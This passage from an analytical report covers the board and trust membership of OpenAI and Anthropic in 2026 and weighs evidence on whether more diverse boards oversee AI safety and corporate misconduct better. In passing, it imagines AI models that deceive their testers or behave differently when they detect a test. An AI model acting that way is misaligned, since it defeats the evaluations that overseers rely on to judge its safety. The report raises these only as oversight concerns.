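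These appointments addressed several of the complaints that professional board advisers had made about the interim board of 2023. Nakasone knew cybersecurity, and Kolter had researched how to make machine-learning systems safe and robust. Nicole Seligman, the lawyer among the three women appointed in March 2024, had managed the aftermath of the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI added two bankers to both of its boards. Vélez, a former investor at Sequoia Capital, founded Nubank, a digital bank with more than 135 million customers. Robin Vince runs the American bank BNY and previously spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs. Taylor said their experience would help as OpenAI served more businesses and people around the world. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took the appointments as a sign that the company was preparing to sell shares to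 the public. The timing supports this interpretation, because OpenAI had confidentially filed for a listing the month before. But Vince also has experience in risk oversight. He was Goldman's chief risk officer, a job that involves telling colleagues when a profitable activity is too dangerous, though the risks he dealt with were financial.

The next director, Paul Christiano, had a very different background. He joined the Foundation's board in September. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate, and said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".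 His appointment comes unusually close to choosing a director for diversity of viewpoint. Christiano is still an adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs and whose members include Nakasone and Adam D'Angelo. Christiano and Kolter attend board meetings of OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models, as observers without a vote. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it decided that Kolter would serve only on the Foundation's board and promised that a second director would do the same within a year. Christiano's appointment appears to fulfil that promise.

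One argument for this arrangement is that a director who votes only at the Foundation owes nothing to the company's other shareholders, and can object to a release without considering what it would cost them. But the arrangement also means that none of the nine people who vote on the company's own board has a career in AI research or safety. When a decision depends on a technical judgement, they have to rely on the two observers, the company's staff or outside advisers.

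Women's share of the Foundation's board has fallen from three of seven seats (43 per cent) after the appointments of March 2024 to two of eight (25 per cent) by June 2026, two of ten (20 per cent) after the bankers arrived and two of 11 (18 per cent) once Christiano joined. Simo's departure explains only part of the decline, since women would still hold a quarter of the seats if she had stayed as a twelfth director. The share fell mostly because the board added men, who also brought much of its security and AI expertise.

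### Anthropic's women came from its founders and investors

According to loops, holders of Anthropic's common shares elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, to the board. Investors with preferred shares elected Razavi. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four seats and had filled three by early October, with Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft who later worked in the White House; and Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drug company Novartis.

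Narasimhan's appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority on the board for the first time, according to an Anthropic announcement that Kingston, a professor of business ethics, dates to 14 April 2026. They lost it in May when Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trust had also chosen, resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October.

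The four trust appointees named above, including Kreps, are all men, although the trust exists to protect humanity's long-term interests. The two women hold seats that belong to the common shareholders and to the investors. Hinchliffe blamed founders and investors for the shortage of women directors at Californian AI start-ups in general, but at Anthropic those two groups supplied the women. Four appointments are too few to show that the trustees prefer men, but they do show that letting people without a financial interest in a company choose its directors does not automatically produce a more mixed board.

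Dario Amodei is the only director in the table's Anthropic row with a background in AI research or safety. He led research at OpenAI before he and his colleagues founded Anthropic. Daniela Amodei managed safety and policy teams at OpenAI, so a looser definition would raise the count to two. Under either definition, every expert on Anthropic's board is also one of its managers, and the directors who are supposed to check them made their careers in streaming, finance, government, medicine and investment. By contrast, both specialists on the OpenAI Foundation's board come from outside management.

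### The trust loses its AI safety researcher

The membership of Anthropic's trust has changed almost completely since 2023. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Sitting trustees now appoint new ones, according to Morley and colleagues, who compare this to how a hospital's directors choose their successors. A writer called loops warns that the trust agreement may contain further rules. Anthropic had not disclosed the agreement's terms as of 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report.

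Christiano was one of the first five trustees, about three years before he joined the board of Anthropic's main rival. Jason Matheny headed the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government. Neil Buddy Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works to make medical care cheaper in poor countries, and Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that also works on health there. Zachary Robinson managed organisations in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence to do the most good. Many in the movement had worried about catastrophic risks from AI for years.

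Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, when he took a job at the US AI Safety Institute. Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group on defence and foreign policy, joined in 2025. Bahl and Robinson then left, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined. Bahl's departure left the trust with no women. In a farewell that Anthropic published, Robinson praised its leaders for keeping their commitment to safety as the company grew. People rarely air disagreements in such statements, so it is weak evidence about why he left.

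In July 2026 the trustees added Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and later won a Nobel prize in economics. Daniela Amodei said his judgement would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies (Anthropic, 2026). Cuéllar left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. In October Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, took one of the two empty seats. He was on one of the teams that discovered that the universe's expansion is speeding up, and he advises the US government through JASON, an independent group of scientists. Of the five original trustees, only Shah, who chairs the trust, remains.

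Cuéllar's move from trustee to executive raises a problem for trustees' independence. Trustees own no Anthropic shares, so they do not profit directly when the company puts revenue ahead of caution. But a trustee who hopes for a senior job there would have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar acted on such a hope, and his legal and diplomatic experience would have made him attractive to many employers. A waiting period before trustees could join the company would address this incentive, which the rule on shares does not cover.

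Anthropic's share prospectus describes the trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine and Stubbs know about security, Bernanke about policy and Shah about social enterprise. None of the four has made a career in AI safety, although Stubbs uses AI in his own research and has written about how hard it is to reproduce results when a model gives different answers to the same question. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

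The current members have other strengths. A former head of the Federal Reserve has faced enormous financial pressure and has a reputation that does not depend on Anthropic, so he may find it easier to refuse the company's founders than the manager of a small charity would. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, which requires judgement about people as much as knowledge of models. But they also advise on decisions about AI's risks, which Kahn describes as an important part of their work. They could use the empty seat to restore the expertise they lost when Christiano left.

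### What the counts leave out

One appointment can substantially change the percentages in the table. If Anthropic filled its vacant board seat with a woman, women would hold three of seven seats (43 per cent), well above the Russell 3000's share of around 30 per cent; if it chose a man, they would hold two of seven (29 per cent), slightly below that share. Replacing one man with a woman would raise women's share by nine percentage points on the Foundation's board and by 11 on OpenAI Group's.

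Small numbers also make it hard to tell a pattern from chance. If each director of an 11-member board were drawn at random from a pool in which 30 per cent of the candidates were women, the board would have two women or fewer about 31 per cent of the time. A four-member trust drawn the same way would be all male 24 per cent of the time. Directors are not chosen at random, but the calculation shows why the present membership of one board is poor evidence that the people choosing its members avoided women. Hinchliffe's figure of 15 per cent across 140 Californian companies is much harder to attribute to chance.

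The counts also don't measure influence. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic each have two women on the board, but one of Anthropic's, Daniela Amodei, is a founder of the company, its president and the chair of its board. She probably has more influence over how Anthropic handles a dangerous model than most outside directors have at any company. But she would also be judging decisions that she and her brother had made as managers, which is a weakness in any overseer. A woman from outside the company might have less influence but more freedom to criticise.

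When all seven seats on Anthropic's board were full, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three. After Kreps left, each side had three directors, and loops found that the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If the board had split along those lines over the summer of 2026, Dario Amodei would have decided the matter.

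## Why might a more diverse board oversee safety better, or worse?

A more diverse board might oversee safety better for four reasons. Its directors may make different mistakes, solve problems in different ways, worry about different dangers, or know about different harms. Each argument assumes that these differences change what the whole board does, and this is usually its weakest step. Diversity could also make oversight worse by slowing or dividing the board, or by making a compliant board look independent.

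### Do different directors make different mistakes?

Audrey MacLean, the acting chair of the AI company Aible, told VentureBeat that AI governance has to come from "a diversity of approaches acting as checks and balances". Diversity could provide such checks on a board if directors with different backgrounds tend to misjudge different hazards. When one director is wrong, the others could then correct or outvote her, so a diverse board would be right more often than a uniform board whose members are just as good individually.

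In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet analysed majority votes between two options, one of them correct. To apply his analysis to a board, suppose five directors must decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and each judges correctly 70 per cent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that one director's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Exactly three directors are right 30.9 per cent of the time, exactly four 36.0 per cent and all five 16.8 per cent, so a majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time. If the five always err together, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single director.

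Such a board is much more likely to have a director who notices a danger than to act on it. If the model is dangerous and each of the five directors independently errs 30 per cent of the time, at least one notices the danger 99.8 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3⁵), but the board votes the right way only 83.7 per cent of the time. In nearly all the remaining cases, one or two directors are right but are outvoted. Letting any single director block a release would prevent this, but if the model is safe and the error rate is the same, at least one director will wrongly object 83 per cent of the time. A dissenter therefore helps most on a board that can tell good objections from bad ones.

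Independence is hard to achieve, even among people who never talk to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence, concepts and methods lead people to make the same errors. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this happens in many expert panels. It surely happens on boards too, since directors mostly read the same papers from management.

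Suppose five directors rely on the same management report about a model. The report is sound 80 per cent of the time, and each director then judges correctly 82.5 per cent of the time. When the report is misleading, each judges correctly only 20 per cent of the time. Each director is right 70 per cent of the time overall, but a majority of the five is right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 83.7 per cent if their errors were independent. Adding more such directors could never raise the figure above 80 per cent, because a large board would nearly always be wrong when the report was misleading. A director who can talk to the engineers or commission an outside test may therefore add more independence than one who differs from her colleagues in sex or race but relies on the same report.

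Demographic difference may still make people's errors more independent. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write an algorithm to predict people's maths performance from biographical details. Two men's errors were more likely to coincide than a man's and a woman's, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's. The women's predictions were no more accurate than the men's. They improved the average because they were wrong about different people, and the argument for diverse boards relies on the same effect.

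The experiment was still very different from a board's work. A computer averaged the engineers' predictions, so they didn't have to persuade each other or vote. About four-fifths of the engineers came from a training course, where the average participant had 1.2 years of work experience. Directors have usually spent decades in senior jobs, which may have made them think more alike.

When directors discuss a question, each can draw on what the others know, but their judgements also become more similar. A group has little to gain from talking if its members already know and think the same things. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which three copies of the same AI model discussed a question. Their agreed estimate was no more accurate than one made by pooling their separate estimates.

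Adding directors whose errors are independent can also make a board's decisions worse if the new directors are less competent. If three directors each judge correctly 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, a majority of them will be right 89.6 per cent of the time. Adding two directors who are each right 60 per cent of the time lowers that figure to 86.9 per cent, even if their errors are independent too. This is no reason to expect less of women or minority directors, since the same arithmetic applies to a famous banker who doesn't understand AI.

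Now suppose the original three directors are like-minded and always agree. They are right 80 per cent of the time, and the two newcomers can't outvote them. But adding the newcomers raises the chance that at least one director is right from 80 to 96.8 per cent. On a board like this, new directors improve decisions only if they can persuade the others.

### The Hong–Page theorem

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, make the bolder claim that a randomly chosen group can beat a group of the best individual performers. They sum this up as "diversity trumps ability". People who think differently get stuck at different points on a hard problem, so one can carry on where another stops. The best individual performers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places.

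*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) criticizes the theorem but gives a small example that makes it easy to follow. Adapted to safety, the example has four plans worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Ann can improve the 25-point plan to 50 and the 75-point plan to 100, but she cannot improve the 50-point plan. Bea can improve only the 50-point plan, which she raises to 75. If each starts equally often from each plan, Ann averages 75 points and Bea about 69. Two people who think exactly like Ann still get stuck at 50 whenever they start from either of the two worst plans, while Ann and Bea together always reach 100.

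The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that:

- everyone ranks the solutions in the same way, and exactly one solution is best;
- nobody ever makes a solution worse;
- nobody working alone finds the best solution from every starting point;
- for every solution except the best, somebody in the population can improve it;
- one person performs better on average than everybody else.

Hong and Page prove that under these conditions, for some N₁ and some larger N, a group of N₁ people drawn at random outperforms the best N₁ people from a random draw of N. If N₁ is large enough, the random group almost certainly includes everyone needed to get past each sticking point. If N is much larger still, the best group consists entirely of copies of the best performer, who sometimes gets stuck.

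They also ran a simulation in which problem solvers searched for high values among 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver had its own set of three step lengths and moved whenever a step led to a higher number. Groups of ten randomly chosen solvers reached 94.5 out of 100 on average, while groups of the ten best reached 92.6. With groups of 20, the gap shrank to about one point.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as stated because it omitted a necessary assumption, that no two solutions are equally good. She wrote that the corrected theorem is trivial because it compares a group containing everybody with many copies of one person. With six kinds of problem solver, for example, it might compare fifty random draws with the best fifty of 10,000 draws, which will almost certainly be fifty copies of the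 same solver, a group no company could hire. Thompson also reran the simulation and found that groups chosen for the greatest possible diversity did worse than the typical random group. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which computer scientists already knew could improve a search.

Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* that Thompson's objections were wrong, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though he thought her point about randomness was valuable. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation 1,000 times in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, and the random group won 97.6 per cent of the time. They also pointed out that some deliberately diverse groups regularly beat random ones.

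But Grim and colleagues found a more serious problem for anyone choosing directors. The numbers in the original simulation are random, so the solvers who do best on one circle have no advantage on the next. They are lucky rather than expert, since an expert should do well on new problems of the same kind. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring points similar values, so that skill carried over between problems, groups of experts usually beat more diverse groups. Reijula and Kuorikoski go further in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluding from their own replication that Hong and Page's models cannot reliably show when diversity beats ability.

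The theorem is a particularly poor fit for a vote on whether to release a model. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (Weymark, 2015) shows that its assumptions cannot all hold when there are only two options. The theorem assumes that somebody can improve on the worse option and that nobody always finds the best one, but with two options, anybody who can improve on the worse one will always end up with the better one. Boards do sometimes have more options, such as delaying a release, limiting it to a few customers or asking for more tests.

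Even then, directors may disagree about which plan is better because they weigh revenue and danger differently. Romaniega notes that the theorem assumes that everyone values solutions alike. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) raises the same difficulty about models of scientists, who can disagree about the worth of an approach after seeing the same evidence. Many people who want diverse boards hope for this kind of disagreement, so they cannot use the theorem to defend it.

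A board also spends most of its time judging proposals that managers have already developed. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026), which models how companies learn from one another, distinguishes searching for options from evaluating them. Diversity among searchers can make up for a lack of ability, but choosing well among varied options still takes skill. The theorem may therefore be more useful to a company assembling a team to look for flaws in a model than to one choosing directors.

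Hong and Page's theorem concerns differences in how people represent and solve problems. They thought it plausible that race, sex, age and geography influence these, but warned that groups with mixed identities often have more conflict and less trust. Someone who cites the theorem to argue for more women directors therefore has to show both that the women would approach safety problems differently and that the benefit would outweigh any added conflict or loss of trust.

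### Would a more diverse board worry more?

A more diverse board might also be more cautious. On average, women and members of ethnic minorities see technology as more dangerous than white men do. If directors from these groups share that outlook, a board with more of them should ask harder questions and be more willing to delay a release.

The first premise has a long history in research on risk. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported that white men in an American survey rated a range of health and environmental hazards as less serious than women or non-white men did. Researchers call this the white male effect. Much of it came from about 30 per cent of the white men, who saw very little risk in any of the hazards. They tended to be richer, better educated and more trusting of institutions than the other respondents.

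Companies tend to appoint rich, well-educated men who trust institutions, so boards may be even more relaxed about risk than white men in general. But most white men did not share this outlook, and a woman who has succeeded in the same institutions might hold it too. A company that wants a more cautious board would do better to ask candidates what they think about risk than to judge by their race or sex.

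Men and women differ only slightly in their worries about AI. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analysed two waves of a British government survey, from 2023 and 2024, with 9,172 respondents in all. Women made up 54 per cent of the people who called AI a big risk to society. If the survey had equal numbers of men and women, women were about 17 per cent more likely than men to say this. But women were only 46 per cent of those who named bias as a risk, and 51 per cent of those who named the loss of human agency, the answer closest to fears of losing control of AI. The survey therefore gives little reason to expect women to worry more than men about bias, the harm that critics of all-male boards emphasise, or about loss of control, the catastrophe that AI safety researchers fear.

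Stephany and Duszynski found that worries about society were a stronger predictor of generative AI use among women than among men. They suggest that women's hesitation may be a reasonable response to real harms. The finding supports the argument a little, because a director's worries affect oversight only if they affect what the director does. However, 15.5 per cent of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes, compared with 20.9 per cent of men. A director who seldom uses such systems may be slower to notice when something is wrong with one.

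Directors are not typical members of the public. When Renée Adams and Patricia Funk surveyed directors of listed Swedish companies, the women were slightly more open to risk than the men and cared less about security and tradition. Perhaps women who prefer safety are less likely to pursue careers that lead to the boardroom, or companies are less likely to appoint them. The survey measured general attitudes in one country, so it doesn't show how directors would vote on a dangerous AI model. But it is better evidence about directors than any survey of the public, and it undermines the assumption that appointing women makes a board more cautious.

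A more cautious board also doesn't necessarily judge risk more accurately, since it will stop more safe releases as well as more dangerous ones. That is an improvement if AI companies' boards are now too relaxed, as many critics believe, but the argument for diversity then depends on that belief as much as on any claim about women or minorities.

Kay Firth-Butterfield, a former head of AI at the World Economic Forum, avoids much of this difficulty. She told *Wired*, in *Prominent Women in Tech* (2023), that OpenAI's board should bring in people who think about responsible technology and safety, and that many women are experts in this. A company that followed her advice would choose directors for what they know and care about, and could still end up with more women.

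### Who recognises harm first?

Firth-Butterfield has also argued directly for demographic diversity, telling VentureBeat that any board should represent society. That is mainly a claim about legitimacy, but she added that white men had created most of the internet data OpenAI trains its models on, which made it more important for other groups to help oversee the models. She suggested appointing people from outside the United States who had not studied there.

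Margaret Mitchell, who founded Google's Ethical AI team and later joined Hugging Face, told Thorbecke that AI can benefit people all over the world only if people with different life experiences are "at the table". She suggested giving a working artist a seat on OpenAI's board, because AI companies were already in conflict with artists over the copying of their work. Joy Buolamwini wants oversight to reflect the people affected when companies use AI to decide who gets a job, a mortgage or medical insurance.

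These proposals share an argument that Cleaver and Lee also made in their letter to OpenAI. AI systems harm some groups more than others, and people in those groups learn things from experience that others overlook. A director with that experience will ask about harms that the rest of the board would miss, so the company will find and fix them sooner.

Cowgill and colleagues partly tested this idea in their experiment and found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased algorithms. Most of the bias came from unrepresentative training data. That fits Firth-Butterfield's concern about where data comes from, but it suggests that better data would help more than a change of overseers. The test is weak for some groups, since only about 5 per cent of the engineers were Black or Latino. The engineers were also writing code to a specification, whereas a director's job is to question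 what others have built, and experience of discrimination might be more useful for that.

The argument is also weaker because companies recruit directors from a small, wealthy group. A Black former bank executive may know little about what happens when an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a loan. The argument applies better to Mitchell's artist than to a director chosen by race or sex, because the artist would bring the relevant experience directly. But others might expect her to speak for artists, although directors normally owe their duties to the company as a whole. A company could also consult artists or borrowers without giving them board seats, but they would then have no vote.

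It is unclear how much experience of harm helps with catastrophic risks. It probably helps with some kinds of misuse. Someone who has lived under a repressive government may see sooner how its police could use a new model, and someone who has been stalked online may think of abuses that engineers miss. But no group has experience of losing control of an advanced AI system. The early signs are likely to be technical, such as a model behaving differently when it detects a test, and a director's race or sex does not help her interpret them.

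A defender of the argument could instead claim more broadly that people whom institutions have ignored or misled may be slower to accept assurances and quicker to ask for proof, which would help with any danger. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that the least worried white men also trusted institutions the most. But this claim depends on directors' attitudes rather than their knowledge, and, as Adams and Funk pointed out, people who reach boards may not share the attitudes of the groups they come from.

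### When diversity weakens oversight

Buolamwini fears that a token director could help a company deflect scrutiny. If that happens, the appointment could make oversight worse, because journalists and lawmakers might watch the company less closely once its board looked more diverse.

Tokenism can also affect a director who has full legal powers. After studying a large American company, the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter argued in 1977 that when a group has few people of a certain kind, those people attract extra attention, and their colleagues treat them as representatives of their kind and exaggerate how different they are. If the only woman on a board objects to a release, other directors may dismiss her objection as the woman's view, and she may object less often.

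The critical mass hypothesis follows from this. When a board has several women, often put at three, their colleagues get used to seeing them disagree with one another and start to treat them as individuals. Numbers also matter in votes. On a board of seven where everybody votes, a lone dissenter has to persuade three colleagues to win, while three dissenters who agree have to persuade only one. But the voting argument doesn't justify a threshold of three for every board, since three directors are a majority of five and a small minority of 13. It also assumes that the women agree, whereas Kanter's argument suggests that they gain influence partly by showing that they don't. Researchers can use recall data to test whether the number matters in practice.

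A different problem arises when several traits divide a board into the same groups. Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan, who study organisations, called such divisions faultlines in 1998. Suppose all the women on a board are scientists who joined recently, and all the men are financiers who have served for years. A disagreement about safety could then set the two groups against each other, and each might stop listening to the other. A board with the same numbers of women, scientists and newcomers would be less likely to split if these traits overlapped less.

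Anthropic's board partly fit this pattern in October 2026, since the trust's appointees were all men and both women held other seats. If the trust filled its vacant seat with a woman, directors' sex would correspond less closely to who had appointed them. But such patterns don't determine how directors vote. In 2023 Sutskever, one of OpenAI's three male insiders, sided with the outside directors against Altman.

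Companies often diversify their boards by adding seats, but larger groups take more effort to coordinate, and some members may leave the work to others. In *The more the merrier?* (2018), an experiment on group decisions, larger groups did not necessarily do better on complex problems whose answers are hard to demonstrate. Many safety decisions involve such problems.

How a slow board affects safety depends on what managers can do while it deliberates. Disagreement holds a model back if managers need the board's approval to release it, but lets the release proceed if they can go ahead unless the board stops them. The same mix of directors could therefore make one company more cautious and another less so. Under either rule, a board that has to recall a model already in use needs to act quickly.

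Some of the costs of diversity depend on how a group's members communicate. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* (2024) reports that studies have found both positive and negative effects of diversity on performance, and that on complex tasks, groups can do better when their members communicate less. One likely reason is that people who share every idea right away settle on the same answer too early. A board could easily apply this by having directors write down their views of a model before they meet, so that a new director states her opinion before finding out that no one else shares it.

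Meeting procedures can't help if a company appoints only people who agree with its managers. Suppose a search firm shortlists ten well-qualified women, two of whom have said publicly that the company releases models too quickly. If the chief executive has a say in the choice, one of the other eight will probably get the seat. The board will then have more women but the same range of opinion about safety. To find out whether this had happened, an outsider would have to compare the people the company appointed with those it passed over, and companies rarely publish their shortlists.

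## Do boards with more women act differently on safety and misconduct?

Makers of medical products recalled their most dangerous products sooner when they had women on the board, and European banks with more women directors received fewer fines. But a study of 3,327 American companies found slightly more offences at those with women on the board. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because some of these studies count problems that companies report themselves, so a company can look worse simply because it reports more of its problems.

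### Faster recalls of dangerous products

Wowak and colleagues analysed 4,271 recalls from 2002 to 2013 by 92 listed companies that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes. Class I is for products with a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death, and class III is for faults unlikely to hurt anybody, such as a misprinted label. For each recall, the researchers counted the days between when the company learned of the defect and when it decided to recall the product.

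Companies with women directors took 28 fewer days on class I recalls, a reduction of 35 per cent, which implies that those with all-male boards took about 80 days. Companies with women directors also announced 120 per cent more class III recalls, or about 12 more per company.

A rise in minor recalls could mean that companies are being more honest or that their products have more faults. The FDA lets manufacturers decide whether to report class III problems with devices, according to Citeline's *Want To Make Faster Class I Recall Decisions?*, and executives told the researchers that companies can easily hide such defects. Wowak and colleagues therefore treat the extra recalls as a sign of honesty. They adjusted for product quality and past recalls, which makes it less likely that faultier products explain the rise but doesn't rule it out. Even honest recalls may do little for safety. David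 Ketchen, one of the researchers, gave Citeline the example of a device whose instructions are printed on the box but missing from inside it. Managers might reasonably leave that batch on sale and correct the next one.

In their main analysis, Wowak and colleagues used fixed effects, a method that compares each company with itself over time by subtracting the company's average from its figures for each year. They also adjusted for the year, sales, number of products, research spending, directors' average tenure, the board's independence and whether the chief executive also chaired the board.

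The researchers added several checks. One was matching, which compares companies that seemed equally likely to have women directors, based on their measured characteristics, when only some of them did. Matching can't account for anything nobody measured, such as a chief executive's attitude to safety. Another check used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how many women a board has but can't affect recalls in any other way. This isolates differences in board membership that are unrelated to how careful a company is. The method fails if the variable does affect recalls by another route, and data alone can seldom rule that out. The researchers also tested for reverse causality, meaning that a company's recall record influences whether it appoints women.

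Even if women directors did speed up recalls, their careers, rather than their sex, may explain part of the effect. Kaitlin Wowak told Citeline that men usually reach boards by rising through business, while women more often come from outside it, for example from community work or philanthropy, and so may think more about customers. If she is right, a man with a similar career might have some of the same effect.

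### One woman or two?

Accounts of one study differ on how many women a board needs before product recalls get faster. In *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety*, Post, Ketchen and colleagues (2020) describe recalls as almost a month faster at companies with at least two women on the board. The passage of the paper that Citeline quotes gives a figure of 28 days for boards with "one or more", which is an average over all boards with any women. When the researchers separated boards by the number of women, class I recalls were no faster with one woman, faster with two, and faster still with three, while class III recalls were faster with just one.

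INFORMS's *Better Gender Balance in the Boardroom Linked to More Responsive Recall Decisions* (2021), a statement from the journal's publisher, suggests why. A severe recall is costly, and one voice may not be enough to push for it. Wowak thought that a lone woman might stay silent, or speak and find no support. Both explanations fit the critical mass hypothesis, but the paper itself says only that two women "may be required". That caution is justified because failing to detect an effect for one woman does not prove there was none.

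Accounts also differ on a second figure, which is that recalls came 16 days, or 20 per cent, sooner as women's share of the board rose. Citeline ties this to a 10 per cent increase in women's representation. A Harvard Kennedy School summary of Wowak and colleagues ties it to an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies differ from the average. Both are probably right if Citeline means ten percentage points, or one seat on a board of ten. Women's share ranged from nothing to 45 per cent and averaged 14 per cent, so a standard deviation of about that size is plausible. If Citeline means a rise of one-tenth, from 14 per cent to 15.4 per cent, the change would be about a seventh of a seat on the same board, which could hardly speed up recalls by a fifth.

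The separate results for one, two and three women suggest that the first woman made little difference to speed when products were dangerous. The 16-day figure is calculated by assuming a steady relationship between women's share and speed, so it does not show that each additional woman saves 16 days.

### How directors influence a decision they don't make

Boards very rarely order recalls. A committee of managers usually decides, and the board comments on its findings. Ketchen told Citeline that directors instead "set a tone, set a culture under which managers make decisions".

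Friedman's *A lifesaving reason to have more women on boards* describes the researchers' interviews with two managers at large medical companies. At one company, the recall committee had three days to prove that a recall was unnecessary, or the company would recall the product. The company's vice president of quality said that the board had set this expectation and that its women directors were particularly concerned about customers' safety. At the other company, the committee had to prove that a recall was necessary and had no deadline. A manufacturing director there said that male directors often asked who would lose their job over a recall, and how soon.

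The two interviews show how a board could affect recall speed without discussing any individual recall, by deciding who has to prove what, and by when. They cannot show that women directors caused the difference, and an all-male board could also adopt the three-day rule. Pay matters too. Wowak and colleagues learned of a manufacturing manager who could earn a board-approved bonus of up to $30,000 a year, about a quarter of his pay, if his product line had no recalls.

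Miriam Schwartz-Ziv's *Gender and Board Activeness* used detailed minutes from the boards and committees of 11 Israeli companies in which the government owned a large stake. Boards with at least three women were more active in monitoring and managing the company, according to the summary in *Gender Diversity and Bank Misconduct* (Arnaboldi, Casu and colleagues, 2021). Unlike recall dates, minutes show whether directors challenge managers. But 11 companies is a small sample, and government-owned companies may choose directors differently from an AI developer backed by venture capital.

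Committee seats may also matter. In a 2025 working paper based on US census data, Malik, Patel and Sandvik found that companies kept more of their better-paid women employees after appointing their first woman director. The effect was stronger when she sat on one of the board's three core committees. Retention is different from safety, but the result suggests that a new director has more influence when she has a specific role.

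### Is bribery a fair proxy for AI safety?

After OpenAI's board became all male in November 2023, a group of researchers argued in Visible Magazine's *OpenAI's Lack of Gender Diversity on its Corporate Board* that this put the company at a serious disadvantage on ethics and safety. They relied on their own study of 140 listed companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission had penalised under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials, and 140 that it had not. Companies with more women directors and senior managers were less likely to have been penalised, but the article doesn't say how much less likely.

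Other evidence casts doubt on the researchers' claim that these violations are "a good proxy for ethical behavior more generally". *Foreign corrupt practices act violations and enforcement* found that the main predictors of violations are a company's size, its multinational structure, corruption in the countries where it works and weak financial controls. A large oil company drilling in corrupt countries has more occasions to pay bribes than a small American retailer, however ethical its directors are. Comparing penalised companies with others is therefore fair only if the two groups are similar in these respects. The same paper found that standard warning signs of misreported accounts did not predict bribery violations. If these violations aren't linked even to the risk of false accounting, they are a poor guide to how a company would handle a dangerous AI model.

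A list of penalised companies also partly reflects which cases officials chose to pursue. Cohen and Li (2024), in *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement*, found that American bribery cases against foreign companies became over 21 per cent more likely before Senate elections, and that these cases tended to be weaker. There was no comparable increase in cases against American companies operating abroad.

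Studies of owners and managers give the bribery finding some support. *Gender and corruption in business*, by Breen and Gillanders, used World Bank surveys and found that businesses owned by women paid less in bribes. Surveys avoid the problem of politically timed prosecutions, but owners run their businesses far more directly than outside directors do. *Unpacking the Link Between Top Manager Gender and Firm Involvement in Bribery* (2026) covers 57,758 companies in 94 countries and considers the top manager's sex alongside the demand for bribes and the company's location, which have no close equivalent in a decision to release an AI model.

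Bribery and AI safety problems can both tempt managers to hide something, so a director who refuses to tolerate secret payments might also refuse to let managers hide a bad test result. But a director who learns that a model sometimes deceives its testers has to work out how dangerous that is, whereas directors already know that bribery is illegal. The Visible Magazine article goes further, arguing that women's presence makes companies more ethical than the presence of men with the same qualifications and priorities. Comparing penalised and unpenalised companies can't establish that, because companies that appoint women may already differ in their ethics.

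### Do companies with women directors break fewer laws?

Corinne Post, one of the recall researchers, told Corporate Crime Reporter that the data showed "a pretty consistent pattern" of less crime at companies with more women on the board (*Corinne Post on Women and Corporate Crime*). Much of the research supports this. Arnaboldi and colleagues cite Cumming, Leung and Rui (2015), who found less frequent and less severe securities fraud at such companies; Liu (2018), who found fewer environmental sanctions; and Wahid (2019), who found fewer mistakes in financial reports and less fraud.

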